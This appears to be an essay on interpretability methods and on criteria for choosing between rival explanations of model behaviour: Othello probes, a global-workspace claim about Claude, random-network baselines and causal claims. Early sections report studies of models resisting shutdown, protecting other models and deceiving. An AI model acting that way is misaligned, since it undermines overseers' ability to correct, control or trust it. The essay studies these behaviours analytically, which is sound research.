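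The shutdown experiments include thousands of controlled runs, so the criticism that such research relies on anecdotes doesn't apply to them. Their lack of a theory is a more serious problem, since Palisade and Google DeepMind counted different actions as resistance. Without a theory of what a survival drive would lead a model to do, almost any failure to comply can seem like evidence of such a drive.

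The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict or because it has misunderstood them, with no intention of working against anyone. Fortune (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human protectiveness learned from text, avoiding apparent harm to other agents, or showing something like solidarity with other AI systems. One could begin to narrow these down by threatening a valuable database instead of another model. If the models protected the database just as often, none of the three explanations would be needed.

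Some researchers now treat the diagnosis of motives as a problem in its own right. *Model Incrimination* (2026) uses six environments in which models behave in concerning ways to practise working out why. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that carefully changing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the experimenters had written for it. It is hard, however, to know what a change to the prompt changes. The clarified shutdown instruction, for example, altered both the priority and the procedure. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that when an environment contains conflicting directives or nudges, investigators often end up explaining those instead of the model's motives.

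### A network that plays Othello

Similar disputes arise over what a model believes. Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and capture a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it at both ends. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "D3, C5", without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. This could be because it keeps track of the board or because it has learned statistical regularities in the lists.

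Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board using probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Nonlinear probes identified whether a square was black, white or empty with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, were about 80% accurate.

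A probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore changed the activations until the probe's reading of one square flipped, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, a result that memorised sequences would not explain.

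The poor result for linear probes depended on the choice of variables. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for those categories were more than 99% accurate, and adding a single vector was enough to flip a square. Describing the board in terms of "black" and "white" is equivalent, given whose turn it is, but only "mine" and "yours" match how the network arranges the information. A researcher who had tested only "black" and "white" would therefore have underestimated how simply the network stores the board.

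A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed an apparently rival account. It reported many neurons that follow local rules, roughly of the form "if someone has just played here, and the next two squares are occupied, the disc between them has changed hands". As with the heuristics proposed for addition in language models, such rules could be how the network works out the board, so the accounts conflict only over positions that the rules don't cover. If the network relies on a collection of local rules, the board it works out should be wrong in those positions, and average accuracy on random games could hide these errors if the positions are rare.

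In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave trained models a small amount of data on a new task and examined how the models generalised. If a model organises games by their boards, it should treat two lists of moves alike whenever they lead to the same board, and be able to tell different boards apart. They found that models trained on Othello tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true board.

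The new results are compatible with the earlier ones because the experiments measure different things. The probes and interventions show that the network encodes the board and uses it to choose legal moves. The new tasks show which information the network tends to use when it learns something else, though the further training may change the network. The new results do count against the stronger claim that the network has a model of Othello that it can apply to any question about the game. The critical cases for that claim are pairs of boards with the same legal moves but different discs.

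### The claim that Claude has a global workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued that Claude's overall cognitive organisation includes a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, which is a theory of conscious access in humans. In this theory, specialised brain processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read.

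Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for representations that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate the average effect of a small change in the residual stream there on the final residual stream at the same position and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

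Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that produces the logits gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers average because a representation might promote a word in only one context, and they want representations that tend to promote it in general. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

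They then tested whether representations chosen for their connection to speech also do other things:

| Property | Experiment | Result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. The researchers swap its J-lens vector for another item's | The new item reaches the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Control | The model copies an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2 | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-lens readout |
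| Reasoning | The model gives the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The researchers swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6, and similar swaps succeed in 70% of trials on two-step questions |
| Flexible use | The researchers make one swap, such as "France" for "China", in questions about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 swaps succeed, or 101 at double strength |
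| Selectivity | The model reads a Spanish passage. The researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" | The model says that the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish |

A further experiment shows that the J-space matters more than its size would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues split their representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they scaled both parts to the same strength, swapping the J-space part changed the model's report in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 5%. In two-step reasoning the figures were 61% and 28%, and the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

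Swaps of number words rarely worked, and Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small integers outside the workspace, or it may use the workspace but represent integers in directions that the J-lens does not detect.

### From measured properties to a workspace

The measurements support a claim about which representations affect which outputs. "Global workspace" is a functional label for these representations. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the representations function similarly to the human workspace, but not that they share its architecture, and take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

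Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and published their views as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of the three commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
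2. Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including a set of specialised modules that all receive its contents.

They find strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second and little for the full version of the third, although they don't object to the term "workspace". Their main concern about the second is that the J-lens, by design, picks out vectors with large effects on later outputs. Such vectors could all be influential even if each acts through a separate mechanism. Some attention heads seem to carry J-space contents preferentially, but the published scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fraction of those contents.

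Disabling those heads would be one way to test for a unified stream. Reports about sports, arithmetic and languages should all get worse if the mechanism is shared, but reports about some kinds of content should stay intact if the representations merely have similar effects.

Butlin and colleagues also doubt that the J-space matches whatever workspace may exist. The J-space has separate vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", but may have none for "sheepdog" if the model splits that word into several tokens. This makes the workspace's capacity, which the theory requires to be limited, hard to measure.

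Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, are more enthusiastic. They see close parallels but want evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They suggest showing the model an image at gradually increasing contrast, which should make workspace representations switch on at a threshold while ordinary ones strengthen steadily. Anthropic's later analyses found something similar for ambiguous evidence, where early layers represented the ambiguity and later layers represented a single interpretation. The model also did moderately worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, as expected if the two tasks compete for limited space. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain, although its successive layers and tokens might partly replace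 them.

Nanda accepts a less ambitious description, a "cognitive space" or working memory for intermediate results. He thinks the evidence for it is overwhelming, and he has replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He has no strong opinion on whether the comparison with a global workspace holds. So far both labels fit the same measurements. Evidence of strong competition for entry would favour the workspace label, because a workspace requires such competition and a working memory does not.

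Nanda also considers an alternative explanation for the reasoning result. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would then change the answer only because "France" carries some of the information that points to Paris. On this explanation, swapping the country and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which is evidence against it. But Nanda found some prompts on which both swaps worked about equally well in Qwen, so the alternative explanation may be right for those.

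He adds that the J-lens reveals variables rather than algorithms. In Claude Opus 4.5, the readouts for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 show 21, then 42, then 49. That is good evidence of the order in which the model reaches the intermediate results, but each step could still use any of the addition methods researchers have proposed.

### Interpreting an agent from all the physical facts

Long before anyone could edit a mind, philosophers asked how far physical evidence can determine its contents. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears an unfamiliar language in which people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either meaning fits everything the speakers say and do if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation. Quine held that even all the physical facts together would leave more than one acceptable translation,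 and that there would be no further fact about which was right.

Donald Davidson added that interpreters must work out beliefs and meanings together, since what people say depends on both. He proposed a principle of charity, which is that interpreters should assume speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis was more optimistic than Quine. If two very different interpretations satisfied every known constraint, he would conclude that nobody had yet found all the constraints.

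Someone who takes what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent and predicts its behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. A chess player can predict a computer's moves this way without knowing its program. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way really does have beliefs and desires. He accepted that two interpretations might differ in places but predict equally well, with no deeper fact about which is right.

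Dennett's standard explains why both sides in the shutdown dispute could find support. "It wants to finish the task" and "it wants to survive" predict the same behaviour until someone offers a shutdown after the work is complete. But the standard alone cannot distinguish Models A and B, because they make the same choices about the notice.

David Chalmers applies these ideas to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to explain systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. He distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time and would be found in activations, from dispositional ones, which are stored in the weights until something activates them. A complete record of a model's occurrent attitudes would ideally show whether it judged the shutdown notice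 to be a puzzle.

A full record of dispositional beliefs is impossible, since a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers considers restricting the record to active judgements or to the most significant attitudes. A critic could object that this still leaves out a difference between mechanisms. One network might store "$p$ or $q$" directly, while another stores $p$ and infers "$p$ or $q$" when asked. Both would have the same entry in the record, but deleting $p$ would change only the second network's answer.

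### Whether looking inside narrows the readings

Internal evidence can eliminate some psychological readings. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images. The feature might have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, but it activated most strongly only for this one bridge. When Anthropic's researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Behaviour alone could not easily have supported such a specific reading. But calling that self-description a mistake in applying the concept also requires a theory of function, which for Beckmann and Queloz could come from the history of selection during training.

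Internal evidence may not distinguish model A from model B, even if researchers find the internal state that carries the odds of a puzzle and can set it as they like. At odds of one to two, A should comply, because 0.5 × 1 is less than 1, while B should interfere, because 0.5 × 6 is 3. But the researchers have to decide which state represents those odds, because the states don't come with numbers attached. A researcher who prefers description A will call the model's original state "three to two", and one who prefers B will call the same state "one to four". If each rescales every other state in the same way, they will agree about what the model does in all of them.

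To choose between descriptions A and B, they need to anchor the scale. They could tell the model that one notice in three is part of a puzzle, record the resulting state, and copy it into a run of the shutdown task. If the model then complies, description A fits directly. Someone who favours B could insist that the model didn't believe what it was told and formed much lower odds. Davidson's principle of charity counts against that reply, because the reply attributes an error to the model just to save description B. So the internal evidence narrows the readings only when combined with a rule for interpreting it.

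Examining a model's internals sometimes shows that a question about the model as a whole has no single answer. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models use many mechanisms in parallel, from memorised text and simple heuristics to compact circuits that capture a principle. They recommend asking which mechanisms handle a particular task, since the answer to "does the model understand this?" may differ between mechanisms.

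In Gurnee and colleagues' language-swap experiment, the model calls a Spanish passage French and names Victor Hugo when asked for an author in the passage's language, yet continues writing in fluent Spanish. The model believes that the passage is French if belief means what it reports and reasons with, but Spanish if belief means whatever guides its writing. Further experiments could reveal more about which tasks follow the swap, but they would not show which of the two should be called a belief. To predict the model's behaviour, it is enough to know which tasks use which representation.

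## Criteria for choosing between rival explanations

Even with full access to a model's internal states, researchers would need a further principle, such as charity, to choose between descriptions A and B of its response to a shutdown notice. Interpretability researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing between explanations that fit the evidence. Each criterion rests on an assumption that needs a separate defense.

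### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports something similar in a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many random versions of a network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. If the explanation scores $T$ on the trained network and $T_1, \dots,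 T_B$ on the random versions, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}$$

If four of 100 random versions match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 5/101, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If five do, $p$ is just over the threshold. Twenty random versions are enough to get below 0.05 only if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

The paper applies this test to probes for three properties. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation.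 Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, but the improvement was small, so most of the geographic information seems to come from the embeddings.

Any pattern in the dead salmon's brain was noise, because the fish could not see the photographs. A random network, however, does receive the sentence, and its activations depend on which words occur. That is probably enough for a probe to learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative. The probe has then found real information, though training did not put it there. The paper makes this point about parts of speech. It also applies to the untrained networks in which Méloux and colleagues found several explanations, because those networks happened to compute a logic gate and some of the explanations may have been correct.

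Comparing a trained network with a randomised one tests whether a finding depends on what the network learned. The test is valid only if randomising removes the learned mechanism and leaves everything else unchanged, which is why the Pythia test kept the original embeddings and randomised only the layers. The comparison can eliminate an explanation that fits a trained network no better than a random one, but it can't rank two explanations that both fit the trained network better. The Clock and Pizza formulas, for example, could both fit a trained network far better than a random one.

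### Choosing questions on which the rivals disagree

The same paper has a broader proposal that deals with rivals directly. Researchers should state which questions they want an explanation to answer, which explanations they are considering, and how they measure error. An explanation $e$ then has an average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

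where $q$ is a question such as "what will the network output if we set this neuron to zero?" and $D$ measures how far apart the answers are. If exactly one candidate has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

Adding a test can never increase the number of explanations that pass every test. Researchers therefore make progress by finding a test for which the remaining explanations predict different results. For example, a single extra run would eliminate half of the 24 interpretations of one exclusive-or circuit. Vilas and colleagues advise validating an explanation at several levels, which also adds tests that it has to pass.

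The explanation with the lowest error also needs to have a low error in absolute terms. If a researcher had considered only the Clock for Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, it would have had the lowest error by default, but the researcher should have taken its mediocre fit as a sign that the list of candidates was incomplete.

The framework does not prevent researchers from choosing questions or candidates that favour the explanation they like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and asks researchers to disclose their choices, so that readers can treat them as assumptions. In a large network, researchers also may not know in advance which intervention will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

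### Matching the claim to the experiment

Some apparent rivals arise because a researcher has claimed more than the experiment supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank causal claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here is how it applies to head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers:

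| Rung | Claim about the head | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | It tends to attend to "Mary" when "Mary" is the answer | Recordings of its attention |
| Intervention | Replacing its output changes the answer, on average, over the tested sentences | Activation patching |
| Counterfactual | On this particular sentence, the model would not have answered "Mary" without it | A comparison for the same sentence, with everything else held fixed |

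Evidence for a claim on one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher replaces an attention head's output with its output on a sentence where the names are swapped. If the answer shifts towards the other name, the researcher may conclude that the head contributes to the answer under the tested conditions. Calling the head "the mechanism" is a further claim, because it implies that no other route would produce the answer. That claim is false for the three name movers, because other heads make up for most of the loss when all three are removed.

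Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. In roughly half, the wording could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That proportion depends on how they ranked the wording. For example, they treat "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, but many researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can extract the information. They acknowledge that some of the language may be convention.

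The distinction between association and intervention matters in practice because a probe can pass the comparison with random networks and still read information that the model never uses. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property from a model was not correlated with how much the model relied on that property.

Counterfactual claims seem easier to support than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They say that such a claim requires a researcher to infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed, and that patching only makes the change. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, neural networks are deterministic and experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. If a researcher reruns the model on the same sentence with the same weights and changes only the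 head's output, there are no hidden factors left to infer.

"Without the head" still needs a definition, because setting the head's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another sentence could give three different answers. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out what GPT-2 would have output if it had represented Mary as the repeated name, a researcher must first decide which activations represent the repeated name.

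A claim that matches its evidence may still have a rival on the same rung. For example, "copies names" and "copies whatever it attends to" are both claims about interventions, and both fit the interventions that Wang and colleagues carried out. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

### When two interpretations are the same

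Sometimes researchers don't need to choose, because the rivals are one interpretation in two forms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the paper approximates the definition with a procedure called Congruity. It compares two networks without requiring anyone to say what either one's algorithm is:

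1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Measure the similarity of two networks by how well a linear map can turn the activations of each into those of the other.
3. Score a point if two variants of network 1 are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of network 2. Then repeat the comparison with the networks' roles exchanged, for up to two points per round.
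4. After $n$ rounds with a total of $s$ points, calculate $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the two networks work in the same way, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the average is about one point per round and the Congruity is about 1. If variants always resemble their own network more, the average is two points and the Congruity is 0.

The paper calibrates the procedure with six hand-coded transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. Each transformer had 100 variants, and Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as strict equivalence.

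The paper then compares GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task, where other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with a GPT-2 model, perhaps because their name movers are similar.

This agrees with the earlier circuit research, but it is weaker evidence than the test on hand-coded networks. The families also differ in training text and design, which could make their activations less alike even if the algorithms matched. The first step requires a known circuit, and Chen and colleagues' searches produced very different circuits for this task. A researcher who started from a different circuit would make different variants and might get a different score.

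Equivalence also depends on the level of description. Every accurate network implements an interpretation that specifies only the correct outputs, but only one network implements an interpretation that specifies every weight. Clock and Pizza networks can both implement McCracken and colleagues' template but differ at a finer level. Once researchers have chosen a level, they could use Congruity to compare rival accounts of a single network by hand-coding a Clock and a Pizza and checking which one the trained network resembles.

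### Simplicity and other virtues

When several explanations pass every available test, scientists often prefer the simplest. This is presumably why people take the rule behind the answers 2, 4 and 6 to be $2n$ rather than $2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$, though both give those answers for $n = 1, 2, 3$.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect simplicity with understanding through compression. A pendulum's equation and starting conditions can replace a long list of its positions because the list can be calculated from them. By this standard, a table of a network's answer to every prompt is a poor explanation even though every entry is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), sets out a wider framework of explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation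 better than another, and uses them to compare interpretability methods.

A standard objection is that simplicity depends on the language of description. Let $g(n)$ stand for $2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$. In a language with a single symbol for $g$, the strange rule is $g(n)$, while the ordinary one becomes $g(n) - (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$. Similarly, "mine" and "yours" gave a much simpler account of the Othello network's activations than "black" and "white" did.

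The simplicity of an explanation depends on the language used to describe it, but information theory limits how much. The shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for a large enough body of data. But it could easily exceed the difference in length between two accounts of a ten-neuron circuit, which is the kind of case where researchers need simplicity to break a tie.

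Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a version of the objection. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts the reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Using it commits researchers to the theory that a network's features are sparse and combine by addition, even if they think of the method as free of theoretical assumptions.

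They are nevertheless realists, who argue that each network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour. The two positions are compatible if the network determines what there is to explain and the reader's concepts and goals decide which summary of it is best.

Because they are realists, they propose a stricter criterion than simplicity. They call it explanatory faithfulness, and it requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. This would count against the version of the Clock in which attention multiplies, since the values entering the MLP filled a disc rather than a circle. However, most proposed algorithms use variables such as "the repeated name", so a researcher needs a map that translates activations into those variables. A match is weak evidence for an algorithm unless the map is restricted, because a sufficiently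 contrived map could make almost any algorithm fit.

Preferring explanations that people can understand is safe only if the true explanation is one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand all the important behaviour of a suitably general intelligence, given enough time and good explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Alternatively, networks may rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which nobody could translate into human terms.

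The principle is a conjecture, supported by arguments for its importance to the field but not for its truth. If it is false, choosing the most intelligible account would systematically favour wrong ones. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether it is true. Researchers have explained how models do modular addition with fairly simple mathematics, but the addition neuron that Nikankin and colleagues labelled with two rules also promoted numbers that fit neither.

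### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test the criteria on networks whose algorithms they already know, such as the six hand-coded transformers. A method fails this test if it identifies a sorting algorithm in a network built to count. The six transformers' algorithms are programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The compiler Tracr can turn such programs into weights automatically.

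Such a benchmark risks assuming what it should test, that each network has one right explanation. Suppose an engineer builds Shagrir's three-voltage circuit as an AND gate and writes "AND" in the answer key. A method that reports "OR" would be marked wrong, although the circuit computes OR equally well if middle voltages count as 1. The key records what the engineer intended, which determines the circuit's function only if functions come from design. The permutation networks raise the same problem for levels of description, because "it sorts the list" and "it sorts the list in ascending order" may both be correct.

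Benchmark designers could mark each explanation on its predictions about interventions rather than on whether it matches the source program. An account of Shagrir's circuit as an AND gate and an account of it as an OR gate would both get full marks if they predicted the correct voltages, while an account that predicted the wrong voltages would fail. The designers would then only need to establish which explanations are wrong.

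Another worry is that hand-coded networks are tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may fail elsewhere. The permutation test partly addresses this worry because its variants had different weights and architectures.

Engineers can also train a model to base its output on a fixed list of named concepts. This settles the vocabulary in advance, which resolves part of the dispute about simplicity. But the model might learn to encode other useful information in the part reserved for one concept, so the engineers would still have to check that each label is accurate. The list also doesn't determine how the model computes each concept, and several explanations could fit that computation.

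### Prediction, control and truth

On the pragmatic view, an explanation need only help people predict and control a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position and denies that a network has one correct explanation regardless of people's purposes. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should measure progress by behaviour on well-chosen tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals. Realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to know what the network is actually doing.

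Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. An invented example shows what can go wrong. A small model flags abusive messages. One internal feature, $t$, is 1 if a message contains a threat, and another, $w$, is 1 if it mentions a weapon. The model flags a message if

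$$2t + 2w - 1 > 0$$

In the developers' test set, every threat mentions a weapon and no other message does. One researcher says the model flags threats, and another says it flags mentions of weapons. Both explanations predict every test result. The developers want to make the model smaller by deleting a link it doesn't need. They would delete the link from $w$ if they accepted the first explanation and the link from $t$ if they accepted the second.

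| Message | In the test set? | Original model | Without the weapon link | Without the threat link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm coming for you with a knife" | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "See you at lunch" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "I'm going to hurt you" | No | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| "Chop the onions with a knife" | No | Flag | Pass | Flag |

Both edited models still pass every test. After release, one ignores threats that don't mention a weapon, and the other stops flagging recipes. If the developers wanted to turn flagging off altogether, each researcher would recommend deleting the link they had wanted to keep, and neither deletion would change any test result.

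Most of the criteria are little help here. Both explanations could easily beat a random network, and they are equally simple, with one feature and one link each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that in cases like this one, where exchanging two parts leaves both the system and the questions unchanged, no preference that treats the parts alike can be used to choose between them. Favouring "threats" because a moderation tool ought to detect them would rely only on the developers' wishes.

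The developers could learn more from a new test, such as writing a threat that mentions no weapon or setting $w$ to 1 while the model reads a recipe. Either test would show that one feature is enough to trigger a flag, and together they would show that both explanations are incomplete. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which researchers can separate in a model's activations only by observing one change while the other stays the same.

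A pragmatist who cares about control has as much reason as a realist to run these tests. If two explanations imply different edits for the same goal, they must predict different results for at least one of those edits, so some experiment can distinguish them. The realist has a further question, about which explanation is true, only when both predict the same result for every possible intervention. Developers can choose an edit without answering that question. In practice, they struggle to think of test inputs like the message about onions before a user sends one.
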